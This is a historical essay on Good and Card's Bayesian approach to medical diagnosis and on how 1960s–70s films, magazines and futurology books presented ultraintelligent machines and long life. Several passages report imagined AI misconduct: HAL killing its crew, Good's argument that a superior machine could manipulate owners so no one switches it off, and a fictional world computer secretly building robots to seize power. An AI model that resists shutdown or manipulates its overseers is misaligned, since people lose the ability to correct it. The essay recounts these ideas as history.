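Card gave an example from his own department, where the odds that a patient who walked in had stomach cancer were at least 50 to 1 against. One man sat down and belched very foul gas. Card took this to mean a blocked stomach and almost certainly cancer, with odds of about 100 to 1 in favour. The odds had risen by a factor of 5,000, or 37 decibans. Card added that this was right only "if those particular odds are correct". A Bayes factor of 5,000 requires that fewer than one in 5,000 patients without stomach cancer produce such gas. A doctor would need records of many thousands of patients to check that, but Card was estimating from experience.

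The film also presents the case of a 45-year-old man with jaundice. As the computer processed his symptoms and laboratory results, the probability of cancer rose. When it processed the fact that he was taking Librium, a tranquilliser, drug-induced jaundice became the most probable diagnosis, with odds of 66 to 1 in its favour. This diagnosis was correct. The case shows how one piece of evidence can outweigh several others, but it does not show how often the method is right, because a lecturer picked it to explain the method.

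Good and Card also studied errors in the evidence. Suppose that finding A is present in 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. If doctors miss A in 20% of the patients who have it, and record it in 20% of those who don't, they will record it in 74% of people with the disease and 26% of people without the disease. The Bayes factor falls from 9 to 2.8, and the weight of evidence from 9.5 decibans to 4.5. Card thought errors of this size were quite common in clinical practice, and calculated that they destroy more than 60% of the evidence that a test would provide on average.

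Some errors arise because patients don't understand the question. In one of Card's surveys, only 71% of patients understood the word "heartburn". His team used a computer to interview patients, who answered by pressing buttons for "yes", "no" and "don't understand". Card later reported that the computer made significantly more errors than three consultants did, although a colleague in the film had called its accuracy comparable to a consultant's.

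### Findings that occur together

The sum is correct only if the findings are independent, meaning that A makes B neither more nor less likely among people with the disease, or among people without it. Symptoms are often not independent. Card's example was a raised pulse, which is uncommon among outpatients in general but very common among those with a raised temperature. A doctor who has already taken a raised temperature into account therefore learns little from the pulse.

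In the clinic of 100,000 patients, B occurs in 4% of the people without the disease, which is 3,960 people. Suppose now that all of them also have A, perhaps because some harmless condition causes both. The number of patients with both findings changes:

- with the disease, 720, as before;
- without the disease, 3,960 instead of 396.

The probability of disease for a patient with both findings is now 720 out of 4,680, or 15%. A doctor who treats the findings as independent would still calculate 65%. Among patients who already have A, finding B is only twice as common in those with the disease, so it should add 3 decibans, but the doctor has added 13. The extra 10 were already included in the weight for A, so the doctor has counted them twice.

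Ignoring dependence between symptoms can also hide evidence. Card described two diseases and two symptoms, with each symptom occurring in half the patients with either disease. Neither symptom alone helps to distinguish the diseases. But if patients with one disease always have both symptoms or neither, while patients with the other always have exactly one, checking for both symptoms identifies the disease every time, even though adding their separate weights gives zero. Card suggested that experienced doctors recognise such patterns without calculating anything.

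Good knew about the problem before he worked with Card. In the 1965 paper he called the simple sum the "crude" use of Bayes' theorem, and gave a series of corrections for pairs of findings, then groups of three, and so on. But 100 possible findings would require corrections for 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three and nearly four million groups of four, and many of these combinations will be too rare for anyone to have seen enough cases. Card said his method had worked well in practice despite assuming independence, and called the estimation of dependent probabilities "the great practical difficulty".

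In 1965, Good suggested that people recalling a word may in effect use only the first few terms of a mathematical series, and that an ultraintelligent machine might use more of them because it could calculate faster. The same mathematics applies to diagnosis, and this is the only connection between his interests in ultraintelligent machines and medicine. But Good noted that estimating the full formula directly would usually take a very large sample, and faster calculation would not supply the additional patients.

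### The values behind a decision

A probability alone is not enough to decide whether to operate. Suppes (1979) pointed out in *The Logic of Clinical Judgment* that acting on the most probable hypothesis is rational only if one ignores the consequences. A doctor may reasonably investigate a 15% chance of cancer before a 65% chance of indigestion. Card and Good therefore wanted a number for the value, or utility, of each outcome, and tried to infer it from the choices doctors make.

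Card (1975), in *The Logical Analysis of Clinical Medicine, Part Two*, explains how. He asked a group of neurosurgeons to imagine that they had gone blind, and that an operation would either restore perfect sight or kill them. The highest risk of death they would accept was 18% on average. Give death a utility of 0 and perfect health a utility of 1. At an 18% risk the operation is worth

0.18 × 0 + 0.82 × 1 = 0.82,

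and since the surgeons were indifferent at that point, blindness must also be worth 0.82 to them. The number then applies to other choices. Take an operation that restores sight in 80% of patients, leaves 15% blind and kills 5%. It is worth 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.82, or about 0.92, so these surgeons should accept it.

Card did not think one such wager was enough, and called valuing states of health a formidable and unsolved problem. It was also unclear whose values should count. The patient has to live with the result, but Card expected that doctors would have to make the estimates because patients often lack the information. He thought doctors should take the patient's attitudes into account. Suppes noted the more basic obstacle that many physicians were unwilling to think about a diagnosis in terms of probabilities at all.

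### How much machine the method needs

None of this requires an ultraintelligent machine. The diagnosis with findings A and B takes two multiplications, or the addition of three numbers. Card thought researchers would need a powerful computer to develop the method and find the most useful indicants. A programmable calculator might have most of the calculating power an ordinary doctor needed, but not enough storage. He also showed a short decision tree, worked out from a large amount of data, that a doctor could use without a computer to decide whether a patient with jaundice needed a physician or a surgeon.

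Even simple arithmetic can help, because people are poor at weighing evidence. Card filled one bag with 70% black beans and 30% white, and another with the proportions reversed. He drew twelve beans from one of the bags, putting each back before drawing the next, and got eight black and four white. Most people see that the bag is probably the mainly black one but greatly underestimate how probable. Each black bean multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each white bean divides them by 7/3, so the four extra black beans give odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. (Card gave 26 to 1.) Replacing the beans makes the draws independent, so they are much easier to calculate with than symptoms.

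Card wanted to leave calculation to the machine and pattern recognition to the doctor. Good had described a similar partnership in 1965, when he wrote that until an ultraintelligent machine existed, people and computers working closely together would perhaps achieve the best intellectual results. The work on diagnosis belongs to the period before such a machine exists, so it does not contradict his 1962 claim. It hardly supports it either, because the method sorts patients among known diseases and chooses among existing treatments without discovering new ones.

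Card's film came out in 1975, three years before Good's date of 1978, and Card assumed that medicine would stay short of money. Britain had about £3 billion a year to spend on health care for 55 million people, roughly £55 each, and he wanted decision theory to help doctors spend the money well. He tested his audience with a list of signs: wasting, jaundice, scratch marks and a patch of darkened skin on the upper abdomen. Many doctors, he said, would recognise cancer of the pancreas in less than a second, but in 1975 they could cure hardly any of the patients who had it.

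## How did the idea reach the general public?

Good's 1965 paper appeared in *Advances in Computers*, a technical series that few people outside the field would have read. That year he also wrote an article called "Logic of Man and Machine" for the magazine *New Scientist*. Toon (2016), in *Can machines become more intelligent than man?*, describes it as a reply to people who held that a machine could never be as intelligent as a human. Over the next five years, a film and two mass-market American magazines brought the idea of thinking machines to millions of people, but left out much of what Good had written.

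### Good and the film *2001*

In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which he wrote with Arthur C. Clarke, the computer HAL 9000 turns against the crew of its ship on a mission to Jupiter. Good was one of Kubrick's scientific advisers. An obituary in MacTutor's *Irving John "Jack" Good* gives his two publications of 1965 as the likely reason he was chosen. Accounts differ about where he advised Kubrick. According to Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009), he went briefly to Hollywood in 1967. A photograph in *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996) shows him at Borehamwood Studios in England during production, next to Frederick Ordway, an aerospace engineer and fellow adviser. Good may well have visited both places.

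Kubrick planned to open *2001: A Space Odyssey* with a ten-minute prologue of interviews, to show that life on other planets was a respectable scientific question. In 1966 he had 21 scientists interviewed, including Good. Barnes (2005) reports in *2001 The Secrets of Kubrick's Classic* that Good suggested telepathy as a possible next stage in human evolution and thought that computers might have personality traits. Good stood by his comments nearly forty years later, saying that his Windows 98 computer told lies and often forced him to shut it down improperly, behaviour that in a human "would be called neurotic".

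Longer life also came up in the interviews, in an argument about space travel that did not involve intelligent machines. In the transcripts at Scraps from the Loft, the physicist Gerald Feinberg argued that distance alone does not put the stars out of reach, because travellers who cannot go faster could live longer or spend the journey in some kind of suspended animation. He added that a longer human life span "would be a good idea for other reasons, also".

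Kubrick cut the prologue before the film opened in April 1968, so cinema audiences heard none of it, but they did see HAL. In the novel of the film, Clarke credited the invention behind HAL to Good and to Marvin Minsky, an artificial intelligence researcher at MIT who also advised Kubrick. The IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* quotes the passage, in which the two men show in the 1980s how neural networks could be "generated automatically", so that people could grow an artificial brain much as a human brain develops. Good later wished that Clarke had put this in the 1990s.

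Clarke and Kubrick kept Good's preferred design, a network that learns, and his worry about control, but left out the runaway process in which machines design better machines. HAL runs a spacecraft and kills most of its crew, but it never designs a better computer. The surviving astronaut disconnects HAL, whereas Good argued two years after the film that an ultraintelligent machine could arrange things so that nobody would switch it off.

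The film has nothing about machines curing disease, but Kubrick hoped they would be a means of overcoming biological limitations. He said so in a New York Times interview from the month the film opened, where he also spoke of machines as humanity's children. The roboticist Hans Moravec cites the interview in *Stanley Kubrick's A.I. film and my Mind Children book*. In Good's remarks of 1962, by contrast, machines help with medical research and people keep the bodies they have.

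### Clarke's essay in Playboy

Eight months after the film opened, Clarke explained Good's argument directly, and credited it to Good, in *The Mind of the Machine* (*Playboy*, 1968). He first asked whether machines could think, and cited *Intelligence in the Universe* (1966), which Ordway had written with Roger MacGowan. They had no doubt that an ordinary programmable computer could think, by any explicit definition of thinking.

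Clarke called that last condition "the joker", since there must be almost as many definitions of thinking as there are thinkers. The condition matters because a computer can carry out any procedure that somebody has described completely. If thinking means choosing the draughts move with the highest score, a computer can think, but nobody had such a description of thinking in general. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had said in a 1961 panel discussion that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes that a computer could imitate a brain only if someone could describe the brain in exact detail, and that nobody could do so.

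Clarke expected machines to become truly intelligent and then to improve themselves in "a kind of chain reaction". Within a very few computer generations, each perhaps lasting only a few months, "a mental explosion" would replace merely intelligent machines with ultraintelligent ones. Good's 1965 argument has no such timetable.

Clarke also changed the order of events. In his version a merely intelligent machine sets off the explosion and the ultraintelligent machine is the result, whereas in Good's 1965 version the ultraintelligent machine comes first and sets it off. Clarke's process can start with a less capable machine, but it assumes that this machine can design a better one. Most people cannot design a computer, and a machine with the abilities of an average person would be no better at it. To begin the chain reaction, the machine would have to match the engineers who built it, or make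 up for its lack of talent by working faster or in large numbers.

Clarke was blunter than Good about the dangers. He quoted Good's remark that building such a machine would be playing with fire, but people had played with fire before and it had "helped keep the other animals at bay". Clarke replied that when the machine arrived, "we may be the 'other animals'; and look what's happened to them." He also quoted Minsky's doubt about whether people could keep control of the machines, "assuming that we would want to", and complained that hardly anyone studying the social effects of computers had faced the question.

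Clarke ended his quotation at the line about the last invention, leaving out Good's condition that the machine must be docile. But he softened Good's opening claim that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine, writing that the survival of civilisation "may depend" on it. He gave a more sweeping reason than any in Good's argument, that machines more intelligent than people could "answer all our questions and solve all our problems".

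Most of the essay is about work and leisure. Good had mentioned unemployment in passing in 1962, and Clarke made it "the main problem of the future". He thought that well before the late 21st century, even a superior person's talents would be as hard to sell as muscle power. A few jobs that need dexterity more than intelligence, such as gardening, fishing and building work, would last longer, until specially bred apes took most of those too. Society would therefore have to organise itself around "full unemployment". He imagined a generation that took for granted a basic income from birth of 1,000 "New Dollars" a year, worth $100,000 in 1984 money. He expected boredom to replace war and hunger as humanity's greatest enemy, and did not include disease among these enemies.

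Good had expected overpopulation once machines eliminated disease, whereas Clarke saw no apparent need for more than a million people in a world run by machines. He assumed that population control would bring the number down, though he mentioned, and hoped to avoid, the possibility that the machines would order euthanasia for anyone with an IQ below 150.

### Long life in Clarke's essay

The essay mentions very long life twice, both times briefly. In the opening paragraph Clarke listed ancient dreams that seemed to be coming true in his century: human flight, the alchemists' transmutation, travel to the Moon and "even the elixir of life". The first three were fair claims in December 1968. Aeroplanes were common, physicists had turned one element into another, and three astronauts flew around the Moon that month. Listing the elixir after these real achievements makes it look like one of them,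 but nobody had anything close to an elixir of life, and American life expectancy had hardly risen since the mid-1950s.

The second mention comes near the end, in a passage about education. Clarke wrote that children's natural curiosity about science, if adults did not ruin it, could keep them happy "for as many centuries as they may wish to live". His subject was boredom, and he assumed that people would be able to choose how long they live, without ever explaining how this would become possible.

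Clarke did not argue that the machines would solve ageing, though a reader could easily infer it from the idea that they would solve all our problems. He wrote that all the machines' knowledge would be available to people, though much of it might be beyond their understanding. He did not give a treatment for ageing as an example. He pictured a small, wandering human population in a world largely returned to wilderness, with the machines' civilisation deep in the sea or out in orbit, following its own purposes. The machines in that picture are not obviously working for people, so even if they could extend human life, it is unclear why they would.

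### The robot in Life magazine

In November 1970, Life published Brad Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute whose builders spelled its name Shakey. Darrach described the robot rolling down a corridor, finding a block on a platform, pushing a ramp into place and driving up it to push the block off. He quoted Minsky as forecasting that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. The machine would educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have "incalculable" powers a few months after that.

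Other researchers thought this might be wishful. "Give us 15 years" was a common remark, Darrach wrote, but all of them agreed that the machine would come and that it could "wipe out war and poverty" and bring centuries' worth of growth in science, education and the arts. This list doesn't include medicine, which Darrach mentioned in a single sentence elsewhere, writing that doctors were already beginning to rely on computers for diagnosis and for care after operations. He offered this as an example of people's growing dependence on computers, alongside a prediction that governments would hand over control of the economy. He named no hospital and did not discuss whether the computers' diagnoses were right.

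Darrach's article describes the runaway growth in machine intelligence that Good had described, starting with computers that write programs, but does not name him. Darrach reported work at Stanford on a computer that would write its own programs for chemistry problems. Minsky's colleagues reasoned that a computer able to program a computer would soon lead to one that could design and build a far more intelligent computer, "and so on indefinitely". Good had made a similar remark in 1951, that a machine would probably overtake people when it could do its own programming.

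Minsky, as Darrach quoted him, also thought that a dangerous machine would be hard to switch off, but his reason was simpler than Good's. Good imagined a machine that manipulated its owners, while Minsky pointed out that a country that relied on a computer to run its economy or its defences could not do without it.

### Did Minsky say it?

Minsky denied having made the forecast. Muehlhauser collected the evidence from two histories of the field and a later interview. According to one history, Minsky "vehemently denied" the quotation as soon as he saw it in print. According to the other, he wrote a long rebuttal, but Muehlhauser had not found a copy by 2016. In the interview, Minsky called the quotation "made up" and said he had shared his colleague John McCarthy's view that hard work would produce an intelligent system in "four to four hundred years". The earliest record Muehlhauser found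 of Minsky endorsing that view dates from 1981, so it is weak evidence of what Minsky thought in 1970.

There are independent reasons to distrust the article. Bert Raphael, one of the leaders of the robot project, said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context. He also said his team was changing computers throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything for him. If so, Darrach invented the scene with the ramp. Darrach wrote that the robot, with the right equipment, could travel about the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, but according to one of the histories, it "could barely negotiate straight corridors". He also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

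Minsky's published forecasts from the 1960s are optimistic but much less precise. The table lists them with other forecasts from that time, all as Muehlhauser reports them.

| Forecaster | What they expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| Minsky, 1961 | Machines may surpass people in general intelligence | "Within our lifetime" |
| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of artificial intelligence substantially solved | "Within a generation" |
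| Minsky as quoted in Life, 1970 | A machine with average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 |
| Other researchers in Life, 1970 | The same | About 1985 |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

Minsky's denial is supported by the fact that the quotation would mean he had drastically shortened his forecast between 1967 and 1970, when nothing in the field's progress justified it. The rest of the quotation is more believable, because he had already written that it was unreasonable to expect machines to become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop", a sentence Clarke had quoted in Playboy.

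Life's readers also got a skewed picture of expert opinion. Darrach reported that many computer scientists thought talk of independent machines was "cybernetic hoopla", but he gave them little space. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, only 27% expected computers to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. The article itself gave a good reason for caution, reporting that Minsky and a colleague had just begun a two-year effort to make a computer understand nursery rhymes, and needed a page of instructions to tell it that "Mary had a little lamb" did not mean she ate it for lunch.

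### Doubts about predicting at all

Some critics objected to forecasting such machines at all. When Minsky offered bets in 1961 on what computers would eventually do, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. He said people enjoy talking about future events that nobody can prove will not happen.

The engineer Julius Lukasiewicz made a more basic objection in *The Ignorance Explosion* (1974), an article for the art and science journal Leonardo. He thought it unlikely that "a merely intelligent man" could predict the effects of an ultraintelligent device, although the temptation to speculate "seems irresistible". In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes in his earlier timeline, Lukasiewicz repeated Good's two possibilities, that people may need the machine to survive and that it may make them redundant, and added a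 third, that it might develop another form of life.

The objection is strongest against detailed forecasts. A beginner at chess cannot predict a champion's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the champion. The beginner can still safely predict that the champion will win, because the champion's aim is known and the game can be won. By contrast, nobody knew what an ultraintelligent machine would try to achieve, or whether cancer or old age had a cure. Lukasiewicz's argument therefore counts against Clarke's world of a million people who choose how long to live, and equally against any confident forecast that the machine would destroy the human race.

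## What did futurology books promise about disease and length of life?

Clarke had imagined people living for as many centuries as they wished, but he gave no figure. Kenneth Keyes and Jacque Fresco gave one a year later in *Looking Forward* (1969), which follows a couple named Scott and Hella through the late twenty-first century. Scott is 45, Hella is 40 but looks 18, and both can expect to live to 200. Keyes had a degree in psychology and wrote self-help books, and Fresco was an industrial designer who also drew the book's pictures.

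A small computer in the wall of the couple's apartment, the "cybernator", runs the household. It is subordinate to Corcen, short for Correlation Center, a six-foot sphere under a mountain in the Rockies that runs the world's factories, transport and farms and has replaced governments. In the story, computers overtook the human brain by 1985 and now exceed people in most kinds of judgement, insight and creativity. This is close to Good's definition of the ultraintelligent machine, but Keyes and Fresco do not mention him or describe an intelligence explosion. People improve the computers over decades and gradually stop overruling them because the computers' decisions keep proving right.

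In the future these books imagined, machines examine and treat patients, help researchers look for new treatments, and replace worn-out parts of the body. Futurologists often treated these three uses as one, but a machine could be good at one and useless for the others.

### The machine as doctor

Every morning Scott and Hella step into a cabinet for a ten-second checkup. It weighs them, measures their blood pressure at several points, records their heart rhythm, breathing and brain waves, and analyses the blood in the small vessels at the back of the eye. The cybernator compares the results with each person's earlier readings, and Corcen then compares them with norms drawn from more than two billion people.

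The cybernator sensibly looks for trends instead of reacting to one day's figures. Suppose the cabinet raises a false alarm in one of every thousand checks on a healthy person, and the errors are independent. Over a year of daily checks, 31% of healthy people would get at least one false alarm. If the cabinet waited for three bad readings in a row, fewer than one in a million would. This would delay an alarm by two days, which rarely matters for a slow disease but could be fatal in a heart attack. Waiting also wouldn't filter out repeated errors, such as those from a badly adjusted sensor.

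The cabinet mostly monitors. The only treatment Keyes and Fresco describe in this scene is for weight. If a person's weight rises, the cybernator orders food with fewer calories but the same bulk and taste. Serious cases go to an automated hospital, where machines diagnose, operate on and nurse the patients. Ten people staff a hospital that serves a million. At that rate Britain, with 55 million people in the 1970s, would have needed 550 hospital staff.

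Keyes and Fresco had some evidence for this part of their forecast. They quote a 1965 article in Time magazine, which reported that hospitals had begun to use computers to monitor patients and that computers could read electrocardiograms, the traces of the heart's electrical activity, "faster and more accurately than a jury of physicians". The passage does not give the number of traces or explain how anyone established the correct readings. The comparison with physicians also covers only one test, and its output, a line on paper, is among the easiest kinds of medical evidence for a computer to read.

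Showing that a machine is a good doctor requires comparing its diagnoses with what later turns out to be wrong with the patients, then checking whether its patients live longer than other people's. Even perfect diagnosis would have a limited effect on lifespan, because a diagnosis helps only if a treatment exists. Keyes and Fresco partly concede this when they write that the daily checkup "may add years" to the couple's lives, and that colds and all other infections disappeared long ago, but that the slow deterioration of the organs is still a problem. The cabinet can record that deterioration in great detail but can't stop it.

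Christopher Evans, a British psychologist and computer scientist, made a smaller medical forecast ten years later in his book *The Mighty Micro* (1979). According to a blog post of the same name (Dunham, 2017), Evans expected a "wristwatch" that would monitor the wearer's heart and blood pressure. This would do part of the cabinet's work with much simpler equipment. Evans also expected the professions to lose influence, but a wrist monitor would do little to reduce the influence of doctors, since somebody still has to decide what to do about high blood pressure.

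Evans, like Good, wrote about ultra-intelligent machines, and expected them eventually to have powers far greater than people's. But none of his four main forecasts for the year 2000 was medical. Dunham lists them: print would be virtually obsolete, computers would begin to replace schools and teachers, cash would almost have vanished, and artificial intelligence would have made dramatic advances. Dunham mentions no cure or longer lifespan among the other forecasts either. One of those was retirement at fifty, which would be hard to fund if people lived to 200. Evans had cancer while he was filming the television series based on the book, and died before it was finished. D'Addario (2013), in *Who Wants All These Cheap Computers Anyway*, reports that Good appeared in the last episode.

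### The machine as researcher

When Good said in 1962 that machines would bring giant strides in medicine every month, he was talking about research. Keyes and Fresco leave most medical research to people, even though their machine, Corcen, is more creative than any scientist and makes ten billion decisions in the time it takes Hella to draw a breath.

Scott joins a genetics laboratory in Calcutta. In the story, human genes carry five billion instructions, and a computer at the laboratory alters sets of them. Human teams choose the projects and run the trials, unpaid, because they enjoy the work. They regard ageing as a disease and are confident of eliminating it once they fully understand it. They do not yet, although computers have by then been cleverer than people for about eighty years. Keyes and Fresco never explain why Corcen has not solved the problem or why anyone would leave it to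 volunteers.

The slow trials in the story partly explain this. Scott also sits on a committee that is considering whether to extend human hearing to higher pitches. The committee already knows which genes to change. If it approves the idea, the change might be tested in a pilot study of 1,000 people in about five years, then made in perhaps 5% of infants, and only after that in everyone. Other genetic improvements usually go through decades of testing. A faster computer would not shorten any of this, because the researchers have to wait and see how people develop.

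Four figures for longer life appear in the book, and the support for them varies.

| Figure | What it refers to | Support |
|---|---|---|
| More than 150 years | A forecast of the average lifespan in the twenty-first century | Better nutrition, genes and living conditions, with a reference to a diet book by Keyes |
| 200 years | The average lifespan in the story | None given |
| 36% longer | People in the story with an altered liver | An invented experiment, still in progress |
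| 89% longer | Laboratory animals in the story that receive a "youth serum" of hormones | An invented experiment |

The percentages are part of the fiction, like the talking apartment, although they look like laboratory results. They are also too small to explain how long the characters expect to live. An American born in the late 1960s had a life expectancy of about 70 years. Increasing that by 36%, and then increasing the result by 89%, gives about 180 years, which is less than Scott and Hella expect even before either discovery is in use.

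The 200-year average would also be hard to calculate, because Corcen would need death rates for people aged 150 and over. The story takes place around 2069, so a person of 150 would have been born around 1919 and grown old with ordinary twentieth-century medicine. Hardly anyone could have lived that long, so Corcen would have to guess the rates. The altered liver raises the same problem, since confirming a 36% gain on a 200-year life would take 272 years. Researchers could see sooner whether people with the altered liver were dying less often in middle age, but that would not prove that the benefit lasted.

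Keyes and Fresco give no example from the 1960s of a machine finding a treatment that then worked in patients, which is the evidence needed to support the claim that machines will do medical research. Their most impressive example of computers in science is a chemical problem that DuPont solved in thirty hours on a computer at MIT. The arithmetic alone would have taken one man twenty years of forty-hour weeks, or nearly 1,400 times as long. But the chemists had already worked out what to calculate, and nobody had a calculation of any length that would produce a drug against ageing.

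Keyes and Fresco see a danger in giving the machine this much control over the body. Corcen has designed the genes of Scott's generation and programmed the finger-sized extra brain that everyone under fifty received before birth. Late in the book, one researcher asks whether Corcen might get tired of looking after people, secretly build a million robots and make itself a dictator. His colleagues call him Paul Revere, after the rider who warned of British troops in 1775. Hella is comforted to see a master switch on the wall. Good argued the following year that a sufficiently clever machine could make sure nobody wanted to use such a switch. Corcen would be in a better position to do that than the machine he described, because it has programmed the extra brains.

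### The machine as a new body

In *Looking Forward*, the director of space research tells an audience that he has had a mechanical heart and kidneys for twenty years. Engineers in the story can also make stomachs, livers and glands that work better than natural ones. They are about to build a completely mechanical man, called *Homo mechanus*, who will live forever. Radio signals from another planet show beings who have already replaced their bodies and extended their lives to thousands of years.

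Extending life by replacing organs with artificial parts does not require anyone to understand ageing. An engineer can build a reliable pump without knowing why hearts wear out. This approach was already in use in the 1960s, when hospital machines did the work of failed kidneys. Testing it requires the kind of evidence that engineers routinely collect: how long the part runs, how often it fails, and whether patients with it outlive patients without it.

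Each replacement organ may extend life only a little, however, because people die when the next vital organ fails. If someone's heart would last 75 years, their kidneys 85 and their brain 95, a perfect artificial heart would give them ten more years, and perfect kidneys another ten. They would then die at 95 when their brain failed, even if every other organ had been replaced.

Durability tests cannot show whether someone whose brain has been replaced is still the same person. Keyes and Fresco distinguish a cyborg, which has a mechanical body and a human brain, from *Homo mechanus*, which has no human parts. It is easy to think of the cyborg as the same person in better condition. But if *Homo mechanus* lives forever, Scott will still die at about 200. The ten-year-old boy who shows Hella round the research centre warns that people might end up like sheep in the care of superior beings.

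Keyes and Fresco also describe a machine called the replicator, whose designers hope that it will one day scan a person on Earth and build the same person on the Moon. They present it as a means of transport, but it could also copy someone who was about to die. If the scan left the original unharmed, there would be two people, and the one on Earth would still be dying. Whether the copy's survival should count as his own is a philosophical question that better engineering would not settle.

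### Waiting in the freezer

Robert Ettinger had already suggested, in *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964), freezing people at death and keeping them until medicine could repair them. A frozen person does not age, so his proposal did not depend on any invention arriving soon.

Freezing the dead removes the need to predict a date, but it adds other conditions. Freezing must preserve the brain well enough for the same person to wake up. Future doctors must be able to repair the damage from freezing as well as whatever caused the death. Somebody must keep the body cold through any wars and bankruptcies, and somebody must then want to revive it. When Ettinger wrote, nobody had ever revived a frozen human, so there was no evidence on the first two points.

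Keyes and Fresco assume that all the medical conditions are met and base their story on the last condition. Their twenty-first century has about 22,000 frozen people from earlier times. Corcen takes a few seconds to recommend leaving them frozen. Some volunteers ignore the advice, thaw the hundred people with the most promising records, and use synthetic organs to revive 93 of them, or about one in 240 of all those frozen. The revived people cannot adapt to a world without money, marriage or jealousy, so their hosts move them to a Pacific island. One man there kills another and the rest hang him, and after that nobody is eager to thaw more people.

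The episode is there mainly to make the twentieth century look barbaric, but it does show a real gap in the plan. Frozen people have no say in whether anyone revives them, and a society with the best medicine in history may have no use for them.

### Room for the long-lived

Scott and Hella's world keeps its population constant, so every frozen person revived takes the place of a baby, which is part of the objection to reviving them. Good had expected the end of disease to cause overpopulation. Keyes and Fresco avoid this by allowing a new birth only when somebody dies. People also choose when to die, once they feel their bodies have deteriorated too far.

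Such a rule makes children rare. In a constant population of a million, an average lifespan of 70 years means about 14,300 births and as many deaths each year, while an average of 200 years means 5,000 of each. Keyes and Fresco describe their nurseries at length but do not mention how few children would be in them.

Adrian Berry, a British science writer, was more interested in finding extra resources. His book *The next ten thousand years* (1974) partly answered *The Limits to Growth*, a report for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and business people. The report warned of worldwide famine, pollution and fuel shortages within a century. According to Time's *100 Centuries Ahead*, a preview of the book, Berry predicted that technology would prove the pessimists wrong and that people would eventually use resources from the whole solar system.

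If Berry was right, a larger population need not go hungry, which removes one objection to longer lives. Life expectancy could also rise, because famine and pollution kill people who would otherwise have lived for decades. But this has no bearing on whether anyone could reach 150, since rich people already had as much food, fuel and metal as they could use and still grew old. Berry's argument, as Time describes it, relies on new supplies of materials and includes no cure for a disease or promise of great age.

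### Why the authors were so confident

Most readers of the manuscript of *Looking Forward* thought that such changes might take 1,000 years, but Keyes and Fresco suspected that they had been too cautious. They based their forecasts on what people want, how they think and what tools they have, and they discussed very long life in the chapter on wants. They reasoned that health had always been a goal, that science was the right method for pursuing it, and that computers would supply the means. But people in every earlier century had also wanted to live longer, so the wish does not help predict when they will.

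To support this timing, they pointed out that the United States had built the atomic bomb in a little over four years, when at a normal pace it might have taken thirty. A similar effort, they argued, could bring most of the future they described within their readers' lifetimes. But physicists already knew how to split uranium when the bomb project began, and they could identify the remaining problems, though these were enormously difficult. Nobody in 1969 knew of any process that would stop a human being from ageing, so a crash programme would have had nothing comparable to build.

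Keyes and Fresco also collected cases, mostly from Clarke's *Profiles of the Future*, of experts who had declared something impossible shortly before it happened. One was the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who had ruled out practical long-distance flight. They concluded that if their own forecasts seemed utterly impossible, they might be on the right track. Good's method shows the flaw in this reasoning. If 80% of correct forecasts for a century ahead seem impossible when people first hear them, and 99% of wrong ones do, then seeming impossible has a Bayes factor of 0.8/0.99, or about 0.81, which counts slightly against the forecast. A list of sceptics who turned out to be wrong cannot supply these percentages, because it leaves out the sceptics who turned out to be right.

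One of their numerical arguments was that technical knowledge was doubling every seven years, but they did not explain how anyone had measured this. If they were right, technical knowledge quadrupled between 1954 and 1968, yet American life expectancy hardly rose in that period.

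## Were there good grounds for expecting machines to diagnose disease?

Diagnosis by machine had more evidence behind it than any other medical promise in the futurology books, although Keyes and Fresco cited little more than a magazine report on electrocardiograms. Doctors and mathematicians had been working on computer diagnosis since the late 1950s. In 1971 a program in Leeds diagnosed a series of hospital patients more accurately than the surgeons treating them.

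### The first programs

In 1959 Robert Ledley, who had trained in dentistry and physics, and Lee Lusted, a radiologist, proposed that diagnosis works partly by elimination. Suppose a doctor knows that everyone with disease 2 has symptom 1, and that anyone with symptom 1 or symptom 2 has at least one of the two diseases. If a patient has symptom 2 but not symptom 1, the missing symptom rules out disease 2, so the patient must have disease 1. A computer can get the same answer by listing every combination of diseases and symptoms and crossing out those that break a rule. Ten diseases and ten symptoms already give more than a million combinations.

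Few diseases follow such strict rules, so Ledley and Lusted added probabilities, but they did not test their method on patients. Two years later, in *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis*, Warner, Toronto and colleagues used probabilities to diagnose heart defects present from birth. They chose these defects because surgery, or a tube passed into the heart, would later reveal the correct diagnosis. Their table showed how often each of 50 findings occurred in each of 33 categories, including a normal heart. The figures came from published reports, 1,035 of their own patients and, for the rarest defects, estimates of what the defect ought to cause. A doctor ticked the findings on a list, and the computer printed every diagnosis with a probability above 1%.

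The calculation also used the findings a patient lacked. One man tired easily and had trouble breathing when he lay down. Using only the findings he had, the computer calculated a 61% probability of tetralogy of Fallot, a combination of heart defects, and an 18% probability of a simple narrowing of the passage from the heart to the lungs. When it also used the findings he lacked, the probability of the narrowing rose to 83% and that of tetralogy fell to 11%. Surgery confirmed the narrowing. Part of the change came from his skin colour. In the table, 70% of patients with one form of tetralogy have a blue tinge to the skin, against 3% of those with a narrowed valve. The absence of this tinge raised the probability of a narrowed valve relative to that form of tetralogy by a factor of 0.97/0.30, or about 3.2.

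In 36 patients, the computer's first choice was right at least as often as the first choices of three experienced cardiologists. This was encouraging but weak evidence, because there were barely more patients than categories. Warner and colleagues said there were too few cases to establish how accurate the method was. They also suspected that five of the findings, including tiredness and chest pain, made the computer's diagnoses worse as often as better, because doctors found them hard to judge.

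### Abdominal pain in Leeds

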